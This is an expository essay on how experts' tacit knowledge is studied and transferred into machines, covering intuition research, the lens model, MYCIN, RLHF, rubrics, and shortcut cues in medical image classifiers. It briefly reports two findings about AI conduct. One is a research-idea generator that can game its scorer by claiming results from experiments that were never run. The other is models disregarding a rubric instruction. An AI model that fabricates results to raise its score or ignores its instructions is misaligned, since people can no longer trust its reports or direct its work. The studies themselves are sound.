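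The program predicted the readers' impressions, not the presence of cancer, with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC was 0.82 for normal images alone, so the program was not simply finding tumours. The most useful numbers included the spread and skew of the brightness values. Leaving out the middle half of the images made the task easier, and the program may rely on features that merely accompany whatever the readers see.

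Still, the glimpse response seems tacit mainly in the weak sense, because an observer with a computer can describe part of it. If so, engineers might build it into a program and no longer need the glimpse. "Testing whether an expert knows something the model does not" explains how to find out what expert knowledge the program would still lack.

### Fire commanders and the two conditions

Some of the most favourable evidence about intuition comes from fire stations. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews make decisions under extreme time pressure. They expected a commander to compare two options, but most considered only one at a time. Klein called the process a recognition-primed decision:

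1. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible action comes to mind with the recognition.
2. He imagines carrying out that action in this particular building.
3. If it would work, he does it. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan, and if he cannot fix it, he turns to the next most plausible action.

The first step depends on tacit knowledge built up over a decade or more of real and imagined fires, while the second is deliberate. Nurses in neonatal intensive care show a similar skill. In a 1993 study, some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and drew out a list of cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

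As a young man in the Israeli army, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his forecasts were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to argue about intuition and found that they mostly agreed. They adopted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

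If intuition is recognition, it is accurate only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Poker is regular enough because some bets are better than others, even though a good player often loses a hand. Share prices are not, because any public information that could predict a rise is already in the price. Long-range political forecasting also seems to lack valid cues. In a study lasting about fifteen years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

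People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands and carried the disease from patient to patient.

A person's confidence in an intuition does not show whether the two conditions hold. Confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is, and people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut. Someone can also be expert at one task but not at a related one. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors who judge accounts receivable well may be poor at spotting fraud.

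The first condition is hard to apply in advance. Kahneman and Klein admit that nobody knew how Tetlock's study would turn out. Calling an environment irregular simply because its experts do badly would be circular, so researchers need a measure of regularity that does not depend on the experts, such as how well a formula can predict the outcome from the same cues.

Screening mammography meets the first condition reasonably well, because the appearance of breast tissue is related to cancer. It meets the second less well, because feedback is often slow or missing. A radiologist who recalls a woman can learn the biopsy result within weeks, but if she clears a woman who has cancer, she may not find out for two years, or ever. Diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or an earlier finding, usually bring an answer sooner. In Gandomkar and colleagues' 2023 study, the best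 glimpsers spent a median of 25% of their time on diagnostic mammograms, compared with 2.5% for the others. This is consistent with the second condition, but it was the only clear difference among the 18 characteristics the study compared, so it could be a coincidence.

Experiments also suggest that being told the right answer does not always improve people's judgement. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled studies in which people learned to predict an outcome from several cues, over about 100 trials on average. People improved with practice, but there was no evidence that outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each judgement) added to the improvement. Information about how the cues were related to the outcome did help people weigh them. A hundred trials in a laboratory are very different from ten years of experience with fires, but the result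 is a reason not to assume that experience teaches people how much weight to give each cue. The section "What happens when experts see a model's predictions" covers feedback in experiments with AI.

### Formulas that beat clinicians

Peterson (2026), a researcher in Klein's tradition, argues in the guide *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise* that expertise is necessary because some knowledge is hard to put into words. If it were easy, anyone could do the work by following a checklist. In many professions, however, checklists do better than experts.

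In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included success at college, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians became absorbed in the individual case and forgot how common the outcome was in general.

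Later reviews have mostly supported Meehl. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians in medicine and psychology. Depending on how they counted, the formula was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of them and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

Inconsistency explains much of the clinicians' disadvantage. People who see the same case twice often give different answers, whereas a formula always gives the same one. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how this reduces accuracy, using 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he calculated the weights on the 11 test scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, then applied the formula to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, although it only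 approximated how that clinician judged patients. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping.

These results conflict less with the studies of fire commanders than they seem to, because the two lines of research define expertise differently and study different tasks. Klein's colleagues call someone an expert if she does better than others in the same job, while Meehl's followers compare her with the best available formula. A clinician can do better than novices and still do worse than the formula. A clinical psychologist who predicts violence may never learn whether it occurred, and the test scores she uses are already numbers that a formula can add up. The fire commanders had no such numbers from which to predict that a floor was about to collapse.

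### Separating skill from noise

Goldberg's formulas removed the inconsistency in the clinicians' judgements, but they would also have removed anything valuable that did not fit into a weighted sum. Researchers use the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, to estimate how much a person loses through inconsistency and gains from what a weighted sum misses. The model treats both the judgement and the outcome as functions of the same cues.

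Suppose that a radiologist rates how suspicious each lesion is, and that someone has recorded its edge, shape and density as numbers. A researcher fits two linear formulas, each a weighted sum of these cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the radiologist's rating. The lens model equation then breaks down her accuracy:

*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes, which measures her accuracy.
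- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the outcome formula. It measures how predictable the environment is from these cues.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between her ratings and the predictions of the formula that imitates her. It measures how consistently she applies a linear rule.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how well her weights match the right ones.
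- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained: the part of the outcome that the first one misses and the part of her ratings that the second one misses.

The two square roots give the size of those unexplained parts, on a scale where the outcomes and the ratings each have a standard deviation of 1. The equation has only two terms because the usual way of fitting a linear formula leaves an unexplained part that is uncorrelated with every cue. Since both formulas use the same cues, the part that one formula leaves unexplained is also uncorrelated with the other formula's predictions. The radiologist's ratings can therefore correlate with the outcomes only if the two formulas' predictions correlate, the two unexplained parts correlate, or both.

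Much of her remainder is noise, such as the effect of tiredness or of the previous case, and noise has no systematic relation to the outcome. If *C* is reliably above zero, she must also be responding to something valid that her linear formula does not capture. It could be a cue that nobody recorded, such as a texture, or a combination of recorded cues, for instance if she worries about a ragged edge only when the lesion is dense. *C* does not show which of these it is, or whether she could put it into words.

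If a judge has *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.7 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, her accuracy when *C* is zero is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. The formula that imitates her applies the same weights consistently, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ, or 0.63. To match it, she needs another 0.126 from the second term of the equation. The product of the square roots in that term is 0.714 × 0.6, or 0.43, so she matches the formula when *C* is about 0.29. Below that, replacing her with the formula improves accuracy, even though it leaves out some of her real knowledge.

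Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, people's accuracy was 0.55, their formulas' accuracy was 0.64, and *C* was only 0.05. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.

Experts may know more beyond a weighted sum than these results suggest. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, in which experimenters often generated the outcome from the listed cues plus random error, so there was nothing else to know. Many of those papers did not report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth set the missing values to zero. *C* averaged 0.13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them.

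Average *C* was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). Novices were less accurate than their formulas (0.56 against 0.67), while experts nearly matched theirs (0.49 against 0.51). The experts faced different and less predictable tasks, and only 27 of them, so the comparison does not prove that expertise raises *C*. *C* also does not measure how much of the experts' extra knowledge was tacit. Some of it may have been facts that they could have stated but the researchers had left out.

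The averages are also open to objection. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies, which could have biased their conclusions. The accuracy of the judges' formulas was also estimated rather than measured on new cases.

Someone with enough recorded outcomes does not need a formula that imitates the judge, because a formula fitted to the outcomes is more accurate. In the example, the outcome formula's accuracy is 0.70. The judge can add to it only through *C*. If a researcher includes the judge's estimates as an extra cue and refits the formula, its accuracy becomes √(*R*ₑ² + *C*²(1 − *R*ₑ²)). This is 0.71 with the experts' average *C* of 0.17, and 0.76 with a *C* of 0.4.

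A less accurate expert is therefore sometimes more useful to combine with a formula than the most accurate one. A radiologist who weighs edge, shape and density almost perfectly may add nothing, because the formula already does the same, while a less accurate colleague may add more by noticing a texture that nobody has recorded.

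## How expert knowledge is put into machines

The formulas in the lens-model studies could use only cues that somebody had recorded as numbers. To get more of an expert's knowledge into a program, engineers have interviewed experts about their rules, collected their judgements on examples, trained networks on records of their work, and asked them to compare or mark a program's answers. Each method requires something different from the expert and leaves out different parts of her knowledge.

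### Interviews and rules

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. It was an early expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. The programmers, whose job later became known as knowledge engineering, went through real patients' cases with specialists in infectious disease. They asked why a specialist suspected one organism or preferred one drug, wrote the answer as a rule, and ran the program on another case. If it gave bad advice, the specialist checked the rules it had used and said which one was wrong or what rule was missing.

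One of the rules, in plain English, is:

IF the organism is Gram-positive (it turns purple under a standard stain), its cells are round, and they grow in chains, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

Each rule in MYCIN had a certainty factor, the specialist's estimate of how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors of 0.7 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82, so the total could grow with more evidence but never exceed 1. A doctor could ask why the program needed a piece of information, and it would display the rule it was trying to apply.

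MYCIN worked well with about 500 rules. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a test on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists, who did not know which recommendations came from the program, judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

The program kept the specialists' rules exactly as they had stated them, so anyone could read, question or correct them. But the streptococcus rule starts from round cells in chains, which a person had to recognise under a microscope. The program could apply its rules only after someone had used this perceptual skill and put the result into words. Someone could write a similar rule about lesions with ragged edges, but a radiologist would still have to judge whether an edge was ragged, and no rule would cover a patch that looks wrong to her for reasons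 she can't name.

Edward Feigenbaum, another Stanford computer scientist, called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck in building such systems. This was partly because experts and engineers had to spend so much time together, and partly because experts cannot fully report what they do. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, points out that knowledge engineers had long recognised this second problem, particularly where experts rely on perceptual distinctions and context. Some knowledge can be lost when people put it into rules, as in the letter-string experiments, where the rules people wrote down worked less well than their own judgement. The experts also had to supply numbers such as 0.7, although people may not know how much weight they give a cue.

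Rules also took a lot of work to maintain. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system, XCON, to choose the parts for customers' orders. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and staff were changing about half of them each year as the products changed. The Dreyfus brothers thought more interviews would not help, because an expert pressed for rules goes back to the ones she learned as a beginner, and so a program built from them could become competent but not expert.

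### Verdicts without reasons

Autor's 2014 paper on Polanyi's paradox used the same difficulty to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer has to spell out every step, so computers first replaced people whose work already followed set procedures, such as bookkeepers and clerks. Many of those jobs paid middling wages. Employment grew instead among managers and professionals at the top of the wage scale and among cleaners, carers and other service workers at the bottom. Nobody could write out the steps of their work, which requires judgement or the ability to move around and deal with people in unpredictable places.

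Autor described two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs little judgement, for instance by laying out a warehouse so that robots only have to follow markers on the floor. Or they can have a machine infer the rule from examples. Autor expected machines that learn this way to be right on average but to miss important exceptions. For example, a program might learn what chairs look like but not that something is a chair because people can sit on it.

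To label examples, an expert only has to give a verdict on each case. A radiologist who marks a thousand mammograms as suspicious or harmless may be using a texture she has no word for, but if the texture is visible in the images, a network can learn to respond to it. This teaches the network how images relate to verdicts, but her reasons and doubts are lost unless somebody records them. If two of three radiologists call an image suspicious and the engineers use the majority verdict as the label, training pushes the network's output for that image towards 1, just as if all three had agreed. If the engineers instead enter the three votes as separate examples, the error is smallest at an output of two thirds.

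Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a large American hospital who were evaluating five AI tools (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021). All five had scored well by the usual measures, which compared their outputs with labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in use. The managers looked into why and found that the expert labels were themselves very uncertain. Lebovitz and colleagues say that the labels captured the experts' "know-what" (their conclusions) but not the "know-how" with which experts handle uncertainty in practice. A radiologist who is unsure about a spot can look up last year's image, read the patient's history or ask a colleague. A label records only someone's conclusion, sometimes reached without any of these steps.

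A high accuracy score can therefore mean that a tool agrees with experts who were working under poor conditions. Biopsy results are better labels in this respect, because they record what the tissue was rather than what someone thought of the image. They also let a network learn signs of cancer that no radiologist has noticed, in which case it is no longer acquiring expert knowledge. But radiologists decide who has a biopsy, so their judgement still affects which cases have a firm answer. Many kinds of skilled work, such as deciding how to reply to an angry customer, have no equivalent test.

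### What an assistant learned from support chats

Some skilled work leaves a written record that engineers can use as training data instead of labels made for the purpose. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Fewer than a third of them gained access, at different times, to an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The assistant's developer had further trained one of OpenAI's GPT language models on past support conversations. The training data included whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it had taken, and whether the company regarded the agent as a top performer.

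Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have captured what the best agents do and passed it on to the others.

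Two of their findings support this reading. After the assistant arrived, the less skilled agents began to write more like the highly skilled ones. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, especially those who had followed its advice closely. They had apparently learned something from it, as Tanaka had from the baker, although they learned by reading suggestions, without meeting the experts behind them.

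The larger gain among novices is weaker evidence, because it has other possible explanations. Top agents have less room to improve. A general language model can also write fluent English and answer many questions about common software before anyone trains it on the company's chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, plain ChatGPT also helped weaker writers most, although nobody had trained it on the best participants' work. Agents did not follow the assistant blindly. They used its suggestions, or typed something very similar, only 38% of the time, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *First study of whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*.

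An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba raises more doubts. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some chat agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, with the largest gains among the weakest agents. But customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. If the assistant had spread the best agents' skill at solving problems, fewer should have come back. It seems to have improved the conversation instead. However, Alibaba's procedures for refunds and returns were fairly standard, so there may have been little problem-solving skill to spread.

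Alibaba's best agents performed worse when they used the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers returned within three days. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents worked, because they handled several chats at once and now stayed away from each one for longer. An assistant can therefore contain good practice and still interfere with the work of someone who already follows it.

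Neither study isolates the contribution of top workers. To do that, a company could train one assistant on its best agents' chats and another on average agents' chats, then give each to a random group of novices. The evidence so far shows that novices learned useful habits from an assistant and that some of these resembled the habits of skilled colleagues. It does not establish that the habits were tacit. Once an agent has typed a good question to a customer, the question is explicit and anyone can copy it. The tacit part is knowing when to ask it, and the assistant could learn this only from cues that appeared in the conversation. A chat log does not record that the agent checked another screen first, or that she considered a standard reply and decided against it.

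Top agents followed the assistant's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If they contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when new problems arise.

### Comparisons, principles and rubrics

People can often tell which of two things is better even if they cannot define what makes it better. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent about two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, but a robot trained with it moved less gracefully.

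Companies use the same method to train language models. People compare two replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

*P*(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If the reward model gives two replies scores of 1.5 and 0.5, it predicts a probability of 0.73 that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible, so the raters don't have to say what they like. Engineers then train the language model to write replies that score highly.

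Preference data also do not show why a rater liked a reply. A doctor may prefer one because it is medically sound or because it is clear and sympathetic, and both reasons produce the same record. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) had raters choose between medical answers and also score each one for harmlessness and accuracy, from −2 to +2. The language model GPT-OSS did well in the comparisons, yet 18% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or −2. The models did not all face the same tasks, so the figures do not rank them, but they show that a well-liked model can often fail on safety.

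A model trained to raise scores based on expert judgement can learn to do so without producing better work. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that learns one researcher's taste from a fixed set of judgements and then generates ideas to suit it. Such a system can score highly by polishing its prose, repackaging published work, or claiming results from experiments that nobody has run. To counter this, *TIGER* rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring it and adds separate quality checks.

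Another approach is to write down what the replies should be like. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", published in 2022, people wrote a short list of principles, and a language model judged which of two replies fitted them better. Its choices replaced the human comparisons about harmfulness. Unlike a rule in MYCIN, such a principle can be used without anyone defining its terms. The model has already learned from a huge amount of text how people use a word like "harmful", so a vague sentence can be enough. However, the people who write the principle can't be sure how the model will apply it.

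Experts can write rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for judging a machine's replies. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria for replies in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a reply should not do. A language model is used to check which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the sum of those criteria's points divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a man describes chest pain and the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for suggesting a home remedy. This rubric has no criterion for tone, so kind wording does not affect the score. A reply that tells him to call an ambulance and also recommends ginger tea scores (10 − 8)/15, or 0.13.

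A rubric separates qualities that a comparison mixes together, and another doctor can read it and object. It is also easier to write than a general rule, because the doctor only has to say what matters for this patient. Similarly, in the letter-string experiments, people who could not state the rules could still mark the part of a string that looked wrong. But a rubric contains only what its author thought of and could name. If an experienced doctor feels that a reply has the wrong tone for a frightened man, and no criterion mentions tone, the feeling does not affect the score, though it would have affected the doctor's choice in a comparison.

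### Choosing between research proposals

For some judgements, even experts struggle to agree on what they are looking for. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

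Before the discussions, two researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another expert would make the same choice 77% of the time.

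The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, luck typically shifts a score by about five percentage points, so 60% is only just better than guessing. The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, were not reliably better than chance.

The researchers had a written rubric, and giving it to the models usually helped. Fable 5 scored 46% without it and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' past choices had mixed effects. With both the rubric and examples, Kimi K3 reached 66%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to look for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. But models learn much less from a few examples in their input than from training on thousands, so the result does not show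 that they cannot acquire this kind of taste.

It is also unclear how much shared taste there was for a model to learn. In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9% because someone did not know of earlier work. Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, caused 23%, and 21% arose because people weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Talking could clear up the misreadings, but two sincere, well-informed experts may still weigh novelty differently, and a model cannot match both. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 had little room to reason in text and no web search, which may have been too little for either to form a considered opinion.

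Models do better at related tasks. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests experimental design, the best model beats the human experts. Hall and Myers found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This may be because textbooks explain how to design a sound study, while researchers learn to pick worthwhile questions mostly by working with others who are good at it.

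A model can also score proposals much as experts do but rank them differently. If a panel gives two proposals 3.1 and 3.3 and a model gives them 3.3 and 3.1, each of the model's scores is off by only 0.2, but it puts the wrong proposal first. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found this pattern in real ratings. It compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, matched the panel's average scores almost as well as an individual human reviewer did, but its τ was 0.42, compared with 0.57 for the reviewer. Without ties, those values correspond to agreement on 71% and 78.5% of pairs.

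### Telling machines what people already know

Most of this work tries to capture what experts cannot say, but in 2021 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained in Communications of the ACM that engineers had stopped using what experts can say. He agreed that learning from examples was right for recognising faces, because nobody has a theory of how to do it, but objected that engineers had begun to use it for everything. Companies were turning their written procedures into training data so that a network could relearn them, and one research team had trained a network on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple, known rules. Kambhampati called this "Polanyi's revenge" and compared it to a new employee refusing to read a company's procedures and trying to work them out by watching people.

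Kambhampati thought the habit was dangerous as well as wasteful. In his example, surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles could mislead an approved program for detecting melanoma. A dermatologist could have explained in one sentence that the ink has nothing to do with cancer, but the program had no way to use such an explanation. Kambhampati answered "Perhaps" to the suggestion that networks might eventually learn to use explicit knowledge, as human brains do, and added that they were far from doing so.

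Language models have since addressed much of this complaint. A company can now paste its procedures into a model's instructions without converting them into examples. Models can also produce rules of their own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test on unfamiliar games that players have to work out for themselves. The model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The notes evidently left out something useful, though the model might have been able to write that down too.

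A model may not follow the instructions it is given. In their test, Baig and colleagues gave the models a rubric with an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that they had focused on this anyway. MYCIN, by contrast, could not skip a rule whose conditions were met. These models accept advice, as Kambhampati wanted machines to do, but an engineer who needs a guarantee that they will follow it still has to put a separate check around the model.

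Human specialists also still supply explicit knowledge that models do not use unprompted. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 17 prediction problems from industries such as insurance and healthcare. The 29 human teams could use any AI tools, and the successful ones added rules and measurements from their knowledge of the industry. The best entry without human help would have come ninth. But the organisers had designed the problems to reward such knowledge. The teams also had ten days, while the AI agents had ten minutes per problem, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the agents could have done with more time.

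The larger obstacle now is getting knowledge out of experts, which MYCIN's builders also faced. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work with organisations that already had a functioning AI system but found its output too generic. Some of the missing knowledge was in regulations and guidelines. The rest was professional judgement, such as a teacher's sense of how much a pupil must write to show that she has understood an idea. Somebody had to draw out this judgement and write it down before the model could use it.

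Models can help interview experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model asks focused questions when a missing detail could change the answer. That should work for what Collins called relational knowledge, which people can state once someone asks the right question. Disagreement with a model can also prompt an expert to state more. At an audit office that Xu and colleagues studied, auditors who worked with a model found inconsistencies in their written criteria and revised them, much as MYCIN's specialists had corrected its rules after seeing it go wrong. Neither questions nor written instructions would be enough for a texture that the radiologist has never consciously noticed, and engineers would still need her verdicts on many images.

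## Whether a neural network knows what an expert knows

Kambhampati's example of a melanoma program misled by surgeons' ink comes from an experiment. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. The network had learned from more than 120,000 close-up photographs of skin growths and their diagnoses. The researchers photographed 23 melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and 107 harmless moles, with and without violet surgical marker on the skin. They then cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

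| Pictures | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Moles wrongly flagged, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same each time, so the ink almost certainly caused the 41 extra false alarms. The ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. This pushed many moles over the cut-off, but the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, changed only slightly.

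Dermatologists often mark a lesion before taking a biopsy, and Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common in the training pictures of melanomas. If so, the network had learned a shortcut cue, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. But it had also learned a great deal about moles, and with the ink cropped out it separated melanomas from benign moles almost perfectly. It did better on these cropped pictures than on uncropped pictures of unmarked lesions, either because other things in the surrounding skin had caused errors or because the lesion now filled more of the frame.

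The ink carried a kind of expert knowledge, because a dermatologist had drawn it next to a lesion that worried her. The network could use her conclusion without being able to detect what she had seen in the lesion. If she marks a mole and then consults such a program, part of the high score reflects her own suspicion, which she may mistake for a second opinion.

### Traces of a doctor's suspicion

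Researchers have since found similar cues in other models. *CAMEO* (2026) describes how networks learn to associate rulers with melanoma, because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, a family of openly available models that take both pictures and text. They looked for words that matched the features of a picture that pushed the model towards answering "malignant". Two of the words were "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin), but the pictures that best matched these words showed blue and purple ink.

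To check, Janizek and colleagues added purple dots to artificial pictures of skin. On darker skin, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" with or without worked examples in the prompt. On lighter skin, they did so only without examples. A hospital that tested the model with only one prompt and one group of patients could therefore have concluded that ink did not affect it. In chest X-rays, the model associated wires, such as those of pacemakers, with abnormality. Like ink, wires are a sign that a doctor had thought the patient was ill. These models are small, so the results do not show how the best current ones respond to ink.

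Checking for such cues used to be difficult because the main public collections of skin images did not record which pictures contained them. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled 20,211 pictures for ink, rulers, hair and four other artefacts. Engineers can use the labels to find out, before training, whether ink is more common in pictures of melanoma.

A cue that looks irrelevant is not always a shortcut. In Brennan and colleagues' experiment, radiologists could tell to some extent from a woman's healthy breast that she had cancer in the other one. If that result holds up, the cue comes from the tissue and should still work in another hospital. Ink is a shortcut because it depends on what the staff do, so it stops working when they do something different.

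### Comparing errors case by case

The ink experiment worked because the researchers guessed what to change. A more general test compares the errors of a person and a model on the same cases. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same cases or on completely different ones, and their accuracy does not show which. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces this case-by-case approach to research on perception in the 1960s. Robert Geirhos and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2020 with a measure called error consistency:

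κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree on a case here if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the proportion of cases on which they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a radiologist and a program are each right on 80 of 100 cases. By chance, both would be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on four (0.2 × 0.2), so expected agreement is 0.68. If both are actually right on 66 cases and both wrong on six, observed agreement is 0.72, and κ is (0.72 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.125. κ would be 1 if they were wrong on the same 20 cases, and −0.25 if they were never wrong on the same case.

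With only 100 cases, luck could easily produce agreement on 72 instead of 68. A positive κ may also mean only that some cases are hard for everyone, since two judges who rely on different cues can both misread a blurred image. κ also depends on how accurate each judge is. If the program were right on 95 cases and the radiologist on 80, they would agree on at most 85, even if she was also wrong on all five cases the program got wrong, and κ could not exceed 0.35. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that some of the low values in earlier comparisons of people and networks came from such gaps in accuracy.

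### How alike people and models are

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, had 45 models name the objects in 80 black silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. The people were right about 72% of the time, and 34 of the models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Only four models reached that figure, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people had a median κ of about 0.38. But κ for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so many of these models resembled people as closely as some people resembled each other.

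*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, put 960 questions about pictures to 20 models and 153 people, though each person answered only some of them. When people had read the question and could look at the picture for as long as they liked, one person's κ with the majority of the others averaged 0.63. The highest κ between a model and the human majority was about 0.4. Some of that gap probably reflects a difference in accuracy, because the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 93.5% of the time and people were right 81% of the time.

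Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the stronger models, about three quarters of these came from three sets of questions, some of which asked about small details in large photographs. People saw the photographs at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so they may have missed some details only because of how the photographs were displayed.

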